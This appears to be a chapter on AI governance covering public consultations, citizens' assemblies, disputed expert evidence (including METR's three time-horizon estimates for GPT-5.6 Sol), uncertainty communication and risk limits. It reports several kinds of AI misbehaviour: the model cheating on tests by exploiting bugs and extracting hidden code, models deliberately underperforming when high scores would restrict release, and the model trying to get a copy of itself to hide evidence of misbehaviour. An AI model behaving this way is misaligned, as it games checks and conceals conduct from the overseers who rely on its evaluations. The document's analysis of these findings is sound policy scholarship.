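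No one knows whether the Sydney hearing made Australians more willing to accept their government's reasons. In an August poll taken before they knew about the breach, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026). A later poll could show whether Australians had become more worried, but not whether the questioning at the hearing contributed.

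One critic of the committee complained in a petition on the website of the campaign group GetUp that the public had only 16 working days to send in submissions. The critic also suspected that the two main parties had already agreed on the findings. A more serious problem emerged later. Submissions closed on 14 September, more than a week before the public heard about the Medicare breach, so people who wrote in on time couldn't comment on the event that came to dominate the inquiry.

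Governments may take a long time to respond to a committee's recommendations. An earlier Australian Senate committee on AI finished its work in November 2024. The Senate expects a government response within three months, but the government tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the committee finished (Australian Government, 2026).

### Who answers a written consultation

Anyone can respond to a government consultation on AI, while hardly anyone gets to question an AI executive at a hearing. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied who responded when Australia, the United States and Colombia asked for comments on AI. They counted the responses, grouped the respondents, and looked for signs that officials had used the comments.

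| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | A plan for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Replies | 510 (447 of them public) | 326 | 73 |
| Replies per million people | About 19 | About 1 | About 1.4 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |
| Companies or private sector | 24% | 9% | 25% |

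Aaronson and Moreno correctly say that fewer than 1% of people in each country replied, but the rates were far lower than that. Even in Australia, the rate was about 0.002%, calculated here from rough population figures.

Colombia heard mainly from experts, but the gap between it and the United States is probably smaller than the table's percentages suggest. Only one Colombian reply counts as coming from an individual, but Colombia's form asked people which sector they worked in, so a professor writing for herself would have been recorded as an academic. The Americans who sent comments described themselves however they liked, and 81 of the 241 individuals gave no name.

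Australia also held meetings, including an online town hall with 345 participants and smaller roundtables with about 200 in all. The government didn't publish who attended, so outsiders can't tell whether these people had also sent in comments.

None of the three governments did much to advertise its call for comments. All three supplied background material, but Aaronson and Moreno don't think it gave ordinary people what they needed to comment. The people who reply to such calls tend to be insiders who follow policy closely and whose views policymakers already hear.

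### Whether the comments changed anything

The study found that officials were unresponsive to the few people who replied, and concluded that public comments got lost or never became policy.

Many of the anonymous American commenters wanted developers to stay free to publish their models. In July 2024 the agency that had asked for comments advised against restricting such models for now, which was roughly what these commenters wanted. But several large companies had wanted the same thing, and nobody can show which comments, if any, influenced the agency's advice.

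In Australia, the government proposed compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI in September 2024, about a year after its consultation closed. It dropped them in December 2025. In November 2026 it promised compulsory safeguards again, after an OpenAI agent had got into several government systems. An Australian who had asked for such rules in 2023 could fairly conclude that the incident influenced the government more than their request did.

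Officials can't follow all the advice in 510 submissions, because much of it conflicts, but they can explain which arguments they rejected and why. American law requires something similar when an agency makes a binding regulation. Under a 1946 statute, the agency must invite comments first, and courts expect it to respond to the significant ones. That duty didn't apply to the American consultation in the study, because it was for a report.

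A consultation that draws few responses can still be useful, because a single letter can correct a factual mistake. The Cumbrian farmers were right about the fenced sheep, and a letter from one of them could have spared the scientists an experiment. Ilse could tell a ministry how long a small hospital takes to install a security update, but neither she nor 509 other people who chose to write in could tell it what the public will tolerate.

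### People chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen at random, usually with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education. Members hear from experts, debate the issue and make recommendations. A citizens' jury is a smaller version. By 2023 the OECD had counted 733 examples on all subjects, but very few were about AI.

*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury of about 20 Brussels residents who considered an imaginary AI system that would decide which households got electricity during a brownout, when there isn't enough for everyone. The organisers used short fictional scenarios and AI-generated pictures to help the jurors imagine this. The jurors ranked the households that should come first and the values the system should follow, then wrote conditions for enforcing those values. Because researchers organised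 the jury, no ministry was obliged to respond to it.

Belgium's foreign ministry ran a larger panel in early 2024, when the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends and drew up nine messages about AI in Europe, which the government passed on as a contribution to the EU's plans for the next five years. The panel came too late to influence the main points of the AI Act, Europe's most important AI law, which EU negotiators had agreed on in December 2023.

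In Britain, two juries of 18 people each met in 2019 to discuss whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. For diagnosing a stroke, most jurors preferred accuracy. For job applications and criminal justice, they cared much more about the explanation. The data protection regulator, which had helped commission the juries, drew on them when it advised companies that the right explanation depends on the context. This result is modest, but it is one of the few cases where official guidance clearly includes the jurors' view.

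The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit group, runs "alignment assemblies", most of them online and much bigger than a typical citizens' assembly. In 2023 it worked with Anthropic to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants could suggest principles and vote on each other's, which produced 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles that won broad support. It later added one of the exercise's principles, about respect for disabled people, to the rules for its commercial models.

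The participants heard no experts and never met, so this was less an assembly than a survey in which people could write some of the questions. The body that answered the participants was a company, which could use as much or as little of the result as it wanted.

In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, a partner in the same programme, sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and brought together about 450 people for a day of online discussion in small groups. They discussed fraudulent advertising, much of which used AI to fake the faces of celebrities. The groups strongly supported making platforms verify their advertisers' identities, and a law passed that July required it. The government was already keen to act against fraud, so the assembly may have sped up the law more than it caused it.

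None of these groups considered whether a company should be allowed to release a frontier model. The closest question they discussed was how people should use AI once it exists, which is easier to picture.

### What people who weren't there think

Even a very good citizens' assembly of 100 people leaves out nearly everyone. A government that wants public acceptance has to hope that people who weren't in the assembly will care what its members decided.

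The best evidence comes from a Belgian experiment that was not about AI. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, ran it online with 3,102 people. Some read about a decision that politicians had made alone, and others read about a decision on which a randomly chosen group of citizens had advised. Relative to the first group, support for the political system tended to be higher among people who read that the government had fully adopted the advice, and was lower among those who read that it had ignored the advice.

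A minister could use this result to work out whether an assembly is worth the risk. Let *g* be the gain in acceptance if she follows the advice, *l* the loss if she ignores it, and *p* the chance that she will follow it. An assembly raises acceptance on average only if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, which means *p* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

To use invented figures, if a minister would gain 4 points by following an assembly's advice and lose 6 by ignoring it, she should hold one only if she is at least 60% sure she will follow its advice. If she has already made up her mind and hopes the members will agree, holding an assembly is a bad bet.

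A government could cheat by setting up the assembly so that it is bound to agree. The assembly's backing would then be worth as little as approval from a testing office that never rejects anything.

In *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*, Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020) studied people in Northern Ireland and found that they were more willing to defer to an assembly of citizens picked by lot if they saw its members as being like themselves. This fits the research on trust and shared values. It also suggests that photographs of the members and interviews with them may improve an assembly's reputation more than a long written report does.

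Reading the members' reasons can change minds as well. In Oregon, a panel of about two dozen voters studies a ballot proposal and writes a one-page statement, which goes to every household with the official voters' pamphlet. In 2010 one panel opposed a proposal for longer compulsory prison sentences by 21 to 3. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil et al., 2018) reports an online experiment in which people who read the statement were much less likely to support the proposal. It still passed with about 57% of the vote. Fewer than half of the voters had heard of the panel, so most could hardly have deferred to it.

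*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) weakens the case for assemblies. It reports a large number of experiments on why people accept decisions. Fair procedures helped, as Tyler's work on procedural justice would predict, but whether people liked the outcome mattered far more. On this evidence, an assembly won't do much to reconcile someone to a model release that she thinks will eliminate her job.

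Frontier AI might be a better subject for assemblies than these results imply, because many people have no settled view on whether a given model should go on sale, so the decision would be less likely to go against what they wanted. It could also be a worse subject if political parties have told their voters what to think before an assembly reports. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

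### Too few people

The usual complaint about assemblies, that a few dozen people can't speak for millions, is statistically fair for a small jury but weaker for an assembly of 100. If the public were evenly divided over a release, a randomly chosen jury of 20 would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 7, in either direction, about 26% of the time. A randomly chosen assembly of 100 would split at least as unevenly as 65 to 35 only about 0.4% of the time.

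Even a large assembly may be unrepresentative, because most people decline the invitation, and those who accept are probably more interested in politics and have more free weekends. Quotas can correct for age or education, but they can correct for enthusiasm only if the organisers also ask people in advance what they think of AI and balance the group accordingly.

Defenders reply that an assembly is meant to show what people might think if they had time to study the subject, not to serve as an opinion poll. Its members spend days on the subject, and others can inspect their reasons. Parliament adopted the Warnock committee's 14-day limit, though nobody expected the committee's members to mirror the British public. A small group can propose something for a larger one to decide, which seems a better use of 100 people than asking them to replace the vote.

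### Who writes the question

Organisers also control what an assembly discusses. The Brussels jurors could say who should get electricity first, but the scenario already assumed that an AI system would ration it. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped to run the jury, found that the format had narrowed the problem and discouraged other ways of thinking about it. They worry that such a jury ends up affirming the technology it was supposed to examine.

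The same could easily happen with a frontier model. The question "What safeguards should this model have before release?" excludes the answer "don't release it", even though it sounds neutral. The choice of experts also matters, because people new to the subject will depend heavily on whoever explains it to them.

East Belgium, the country's small German-speaking region, has a partial answer. Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot like the assembly members, has picked the subjects for its citizens' assemblies. Organisers elsewhere could at least let members call their own witnesses and reject the question. This makes an assembly less predictable, which will deter some ministers.

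Assemblies also can't assess every part of a justification. Pop Stefanija and Heyman list the conditions that suit a jury, among them that the issue should involve trade-offs and values and have no clear right answer. How much risk is tolerable is such an issue. Whether a model can break into a hospital network is a technical question that citizens can't settle by deliberating, so an assembly asked to confirm the results of a minister's testers can only give an opinion about the testers.

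### Advice as cover

The most cynical use of any of these routes is for show. A government holds a consultation and then does what it had already planned. Hearings can serve the same purpose. For seven weeks the Australian public could watch politicians scold OpenAI, while the emails about the government's own delays remained unpublished.

After the yellow vest protests in France, President Emmanuel Macron set up a climate assembly of 150 citizens and promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". The assembly made 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three almost at once, and ministers weakened many others. When the members met again in early 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it 3.3 out of 10. Judging by the Belgian experiment, Macron might have been better off not convening the assembly at all.

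He could instead have promised less and kept to it. In East Belgium, the parliament has to debate an assembly's recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any. Politicians are still free to refuse, as they should be, since voters can remove them but not the assembly. But they have to explain the refusal in public, where the assembly's members can say whether the explanation is any good.

Time is a harder problem for frontier AI. The French assembly met for about nine months, but under the American order of June 2026, officials may see a model for no more than 30 days before its release. No assembly can fit into that period, so assemblies would have to work on standing rules, such as how much danger would justify delaying any model, before ministers or companies know which product the rules will affect.

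## When experts dispute the evidence

A rule that delays any model above a certain level of danger requires someone to judge whether a model has reached that level. Qualified people often disagree about this, so a government and its critics can usually each find an expert who supports their position. The experts are arguing about several different questions, although from outside this looks like one argument about whether AI is dangerous. More research would settle only some of these questions.

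### What the experts disagree about

Some disputes are about facts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find it difficult to judge how far practical obstacles still stop people who want to make biological or chemical weapons with an AI system's help. Experiments could narrow that dispute. In other cases, only the developer has the answer. Developers know what data they used and what safety problems came up during development, but they keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate commercial or security reasons.

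Experts can also accept a test score but dispute what it measures. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well as other models on standard tests. In other experiments, models did worse on ability tests when told that a high score would restrict their release.

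Disputes about forecasts are even harder to resolve, because testing today's models can't settle them. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. Some experts think later systems could cause human extinction. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. With each wording, more than a third of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher.

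Even people who agree about the evidence may disagree about how much proof should trigger action. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Someone who wants proof of danger before acting would call the safeguards premature, while someone who wants proof of safety would ask why the companies released the models at all. A minister who responds by ordering another study will probably get more data without resolving the disagreement.

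### One model, three estimates

A dispute about what a test measures can change its result more than twentyfold. METR (2026), an American research organisation that tests AI models, reported such a case on 26 June after trying to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete.

METR uses tasks for which it has an estimate of how long a skilled person would need. Longer tasks are usually harder for a model, so METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

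P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task would take a person, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR reports *h*, the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2, so *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

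Suppose a model tries 10 long tasks, solves 2 honestly, cheats on 5 and fails 3. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (2 out of 5) if the testers throw out the cheating attempts. METR's real data gave three very different time horizons, and an official could base a different justification on each.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | What an official could argue |
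|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model is no more able than one already on sale, so the government should allow it |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Nobody knows what the model can do, so its release should wait for a better test |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | The model can do weeks of skilled work, so the government should restrict it |

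Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly the same as the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The interval around the lowest estimate contains neither of the other two. It accounts for chance variation under one scoring method, but not for the possibility that another method would have been better. An official who announced "11.3 hours, and certainly no more than 40" would sound candid and precise but leave out most of the uncertainty.

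The right way to score cheating depends partly on what one wants to know. An employer who needs working software should count it as failure. Someone worried about hackers might think a model that breaks into its own test has shown the skill that matters. But breaking in does not show that it could do seven weeks of honest work, though the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

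METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals at software and research tasks and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

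On the same day, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced the limited release that the US government had asked for. Officials could have accurately quoted METR's figure of 270 hours to defend that restriction, or its figure of 11.3 hours to argue for ending it.

### Testing the test

The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar difficulty in physics in his book *Changing Order* (1985). In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars, which should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. Other teams built detectors and mostly found nothing. To tell whether a detector worked, physicists needed to know whether there were detectable waves, which was what they had built the detectors to find out. Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress. He argued that results alone couldn't resolve it, and that physicists ended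 the dispute partly by judging one another's skill and reputation.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that Weber's critics had ordinary good reasons to reject his claim. They had fed artificial pulses of known strength into the detectors, and Weber's analysis method was worse than theirs at finding them. Weber had also reported matching signals from a second laboratory, but because of a confusion over time zones, he had compared recordings made more than four hours apart. Franklin seems right that the critics had more than reputation on their side. Still, the artificial pulses were a fair check only if real waves resembled them, which Weber disputed.

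AI testers can run a comparable check by training a model to hide a skill and seeing whether their test reveals it. This has the same weakness as Weber's pulses, since a model that hides a skill without being trained to might do so differently. METR had to rely on outside evidence to interpret its time horizons, which was reasonable because it considers its tasks unreliable for horizons anywhere near 270 hours. But someone who expects AI to improve in sudden jumps could object that METR used the past trend to dismiss a sign that the trend had broken.

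The regress is worse for tests of how a model behaves. METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more about future models that misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says ordinary testing before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour well, and that telling them apart would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

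A sceptical citizen could fairly complain that, by this reasoning, bad behaviour is reassuring and good behaviour is alarming. The reasoning is defensible, but an official who relied on it after the test would seem to be making excuses. She would be more convincing if she had announced beforehand which results would lead her to allow the model and which to stop it.

### How much evidence is enough

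In a 1953 article, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

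The same reasoning applies to a minister who must decide whether to restrict a model. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss if she releases a dangerous one, and *C* the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restriction has the lower expected cost if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If she thinks the loss would be 9 times the cost, she should restrict the model once the chance of danger exceeds 10%. A colleague who thinks the loss would be only twice the cost should wait until the chance exceeds 33%. If their experts put the chance at 20%, she should restrict the model and her colleague should wait, even though they agree on how likely it is to be dangerous. The formula also needs a figure for *L*, which is hard to estimate when nobody agrees how bad the worst outcome could be.

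Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. One finding may inform many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof would suit them all. Jeffrey's view also suits democracy, because voters can remove a minister who weighs the stakes badly but have no such power over a laboratory.

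Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and the evidence for that may also be too weak. Heather Douglas extended his argument in 2000 by showing that value judgements can enter much earlier, when scientists decide what to record as data. One of her examples was a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in rats. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 counted different numbers of tumours. An expert has some reason to count the borderline cases if they most fear missing a poison, and to leave them out if they most fear a needless ban. Douglas thinks values help decide how much evidence is enough, but may not replace evidence.

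METR's treatment of cheating supports both sides. It published all three estimates, so readers could apply their own standard of proof, as Jeffrey would have wanted. But it first had to decide what counted as cheating, and no laboratory can publish its results under every definition. A testing office could at least publish results under the main alternative definitions and say which error it had tried harder to avoid. The minister would then have to defend her own weighing of the stakes as part of the claim about how much risk is tolerable, instead of attributing it to the testers.

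Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem of timing, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The first edition of their report already named the dilemma, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised on state policy, quoted it.

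Evidence about AI models goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continues and officials spend 14 months studying a model, the newest models will by then handle tasks about four times as long. Even an excellent study may therefore describe a model that few people still use.

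In this dilemma, one error is often worse than the other. A government can lift a temporary limit on a model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Temporary rules can still last for decades, however, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers found. Some measures would also produce the missing evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, suggests that governments set up systems for developers to report what they learn. People who think AI is harmless and people who think it is dangerous could both support this, since each group expects the reports to support its view.

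### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Officials often fear that the public will mistake an admission of doubt for incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, people read a statistic about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only the number. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people. A third group saw the number with a statement that there was some uncertainty and it could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. The difference between the first two averages was small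 enough to be due to chance.

When van der Bles and colleagues combined the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. The range did not detectably affect trust in the people who produced the number. One experiment used figures on immigration, a much more divisive subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less but reacted to uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

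In the BBC experiment, some readers of a real article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw the same figure with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem less certain but didn't reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. These readers already thought highly of the statisticians, though, which made them less likely to lose trust.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Everyone read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a 7-point scale, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

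People's initial trust in the number varied by country, but they reacted to uncertainty in much the same way everywhere except South Korea, where the range reduced trust more. This is some evidence against the idea that uncertainty must be communicated differently to each public. But Kerr and colleagues didn't design the study to compare cultures, and they tested only one kind of message.

Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range, but their own British experiment with such a forecast found no loss of trust. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In several American studies described in a 2019 review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty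 and incompetence.

These experiments do not show that the public would react calmly to METR's three estimates. The top of the BBC's range was about a tenth higher than the bottom, while the top of METR's middle interval was almost 900 times the bottom. The experiments also gave people a range from a single accepted method, whereas METR doubted the method behind its own estimates. Van der Bles and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how people react to doubts about the quality of the underlying evidence.

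Admitting uncertainty never raised trust in these two sets of experiments either. Its main benefit may come later, if the official turns out to be wrong. In an experiment by Batteux and colleagues (2022), British adults read either a certain or a cautious government announcement about a vaccine, and then read that the vaccine worked less well than expected. Trust in the government fell more among those who had read the certain version. The British government had lost trust in much the same way when its assurances about beef proved wrong.

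### When experts contradict one another

Open disagreement among experts seems to do more damage than a stated range of uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty in 2020 and found that error ranges and probabilities usually had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while disagreement among scientists usually had negative ones. People may reasonably learn more from disagreement, because it suggests that at least one side is using the wrong method, while a range indicates how precise a method is.

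When experts disagree, the most confident one can gain an advantage that has little to do with evidence. In her essay on trust in America, Jasanoff describes how the French physician Didier Raoult promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. Many colleagues had long been suspicious of his work, but he had excellent credentials, sat on the government's advisory committee and offered certainty when people badly wanted it. He won powerful supporters in France and abroad.

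Some advisory committees avoid publishing dissenting opinions, as Jasanoff notes, while others think that dissent adds to their credibility. A government would struggle to keep expert disagreements about frontier AI private, because many of the dissenters work outside government and talk to the press. It would probably be safer to have experts on both sides write a joint statement setting out what they agree on, where they differ and which result would change each side's mind. METR did something like this on its own with its three estimates. If three rival laboratories had each published one of them, the news would have been that experts couldn't agree whether the model was ordinary or extraordinary.

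### How public and expert estimates differ

The public also disagrees with AI researchers and is generally more worried. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 120 AI researchers and 400 registered American voters about 18 possible harms, from invasions of privacy to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and the difference was about twice as large for damage as for likelihood. Voters also gave relatively more weight to deliberate misuse, such as terrorism, and more of them wanted to slow AI down.

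Despite their differences, both voters and researchers thought catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation were less likely than economic or ethical harms, but would be worse. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of researchers wanted technology companies to do so.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But the experts were evidently no more satisfied with government oversight, since more than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much.

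Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't assume that the experts are right and the public is wrong when their estimates differ, because voters may be alarmist but researchers may also play down risks that their own work creates. Publishing papers on machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on terrorism or unemployment. The researchers in the study may also be atypical, because only 120 of the 8,000 contacted (1.5%) agreed to take part, and those with strong opinions about risk were presumably more likely to reply. A minister who says that "the experts" are less worried than the public should therefore say which experts she means and what they were asked.

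### Consensus messages and their limits

When experts do agree, telling people so has some effect. Sander van der Linden, who worked on the uncertainty experiments, is also a leading advocate of such messages. In a 2015 study, he and his colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans were causing climate change. People raised their estimates of scientific agreement, and the researchers argued that this led to small increases in belief, worry and support for action.

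Later work gives stronger evidence that messages about scientific consensus change people's estimates of scientific agreement than that they change people's own beliefs or support for action. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined experiments on climate change, vaccines and GM food. Consensus messages raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but belief in the facts by only 0.12. In a 27-country study by Večkalov and colleagues (2024), climate messages clearly raised perceived agreement but had very small effects on belief and worry. They didn't directly increase support for public action.

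Jasanoff's case against relying on the authority of science draws on the pandemic. American officials presented restrictions as following directly from the science, so opponents attacked the science. The French and Germans argued more about emergency powers and whether the rules were proportionate, while the British argued more about whether the prime minister and his advisers had obeyed the rules. By her account, the authority of science was weakest in the United States, which relied on it most. The comparison is suggestive, but the United States also had unusually divided parties, and her study of national responses was incomplete when she wrote.

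She and van der Linden disagree less than they seem to, because his experiments mostly measure beliefs about facts, whereas she is concerned with whether people accept a decision. A consensus message, like other facts, does little to persuade someone who objects to the level of risk or to the person deciding. Its weak effect on support for action fits her view.

A consensus message also has to be true, and researchers don't agree about the chance of catastrophe from frontier AI. A government that announced a consensus on either danger or safety would mislead people, and any prominent dissenter could expose it. The Singapore statement mainly covers what scientists should study next, and it acknowledges that the discussion leaves out much of the world, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI.

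Jasanoff recommends that officials involve more people in framing the question, pay more attention to dissent, and admit when a restriction rests on prudence and concern for others rather than on settled science. A minister could have said of GPT-5.6 Sol that testers' estimates ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, that she couldn't tell which was closest, and that she was limiting the release for two months because she thought underestimating the model would be worse than delaying it. Saying only that the evidence was uncertain would have been the kind of vague statement that, in the experiments, lowered trust.

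## When the worst harm has no agreed limit

A minister who weighs the harm from a dangerous model against the benefits lost by delaying a harmless one needs a figure for that harm. Officials who license chemical plants can usually produce such a figure because they know roughly how many people live nearby. Expert views of the worst case for frontier AI range from expensive computer break-ins to human extinction.

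### Published limits on the risk of death

Regulators ordinarily multiply the chance of a harm by its size. Suppose a factory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten people, and a new valve would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. On average the valve would prevent 0.009 deaths a year. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial dangers in Britain, valued preventing one death at about £1 million (*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*). At that price the valve is worth about £9,000 a year.

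HSE also sets limits on risk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, complained in 1986 that people had too little information to understand how officials regulated nuclear safety. HSE responded by publishing its limits in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comment. HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk in return for some benefit, as long as somebody keeps it under review and reduces it where possible. They take an acceptable risk more or less as it is.

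| Yearly risk of death for one person | How HSE used the figure in 1992 | A risk of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should face | Working in the riskier parts of mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a large industrial plant should impose on a member of the public | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for a new nuclear power station | Working in the safest industries |
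| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | Electrocution at home |

Between the highest and lowest limits, the operator must make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. HSE later applied the same scheme to chemical sites and other major hazards, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*.

HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers it intolerable for a single industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The figure comes from Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and gas installations on the Thames. After safety improvements there, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The limit is therefore based on a political decision about one place.

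These rules set limits that differ by a factor of 80 million when the possible harm is the death of everyone. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction would just meet the limit for individuals, although it amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. The limit for large accidents allows 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, or an average of 0.01 deaths a year. At that average, an accident that killed 8 billion people would be tolerable only if its yearly chance were below 1 in 800 billion.

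HSE never intended such a calculation. It limits the 50-death rule to major industrial sites, and it accepts that society refuses some risks, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme.

### Why the average depends on the assumed worst case

A risk can defeat the usual arithmetic long before it threatens everyone. Suppose that AI accidents cost at least £1 million each, and that the chance of an accident costing more than *x* million pounds is

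P(loss > *x*) = *x*^(−0.5), for *x* of at least 1

Half of these accidents would cost less than £4 million. One in ten would cost more than £100 million, and one in a hundred more than £10 billion. The curve never reaches zero, so an official who wants an average has to decide on the largest loss that could happen, *M*. She leaves out everything above *M* and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average loss is then

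(√*M* − 1) ÷ (1 − 1/√*M*) = √*M*

The top of the fraction adds up every loss from 1 to *M*, each multiplied by its probability, and the bottom is the chance that a loss is no bigger than *M*.

If she caps losses at £10 billion, *M* is 10,000 and the average accident costs £100 million. If she caps them at £100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year, *M* is 100 million and the average is £10 billion. Suppose a safeguard would cost £1 billion for each accident it prevented. It would be worth the money only under the higher cap. The official has in effect made the decision by choosing *M*, possibly in a technical appendix that journalists are unlikely to read.

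If she is wrong, she won't find out quickly from experience. The typical accident costs about £4 million under either cap, and even if the higher cap is right, only about 1 accident in 100 will cost more than £10 billion. After 50 accidents, there would still be a 61% chance that none had cost that much.

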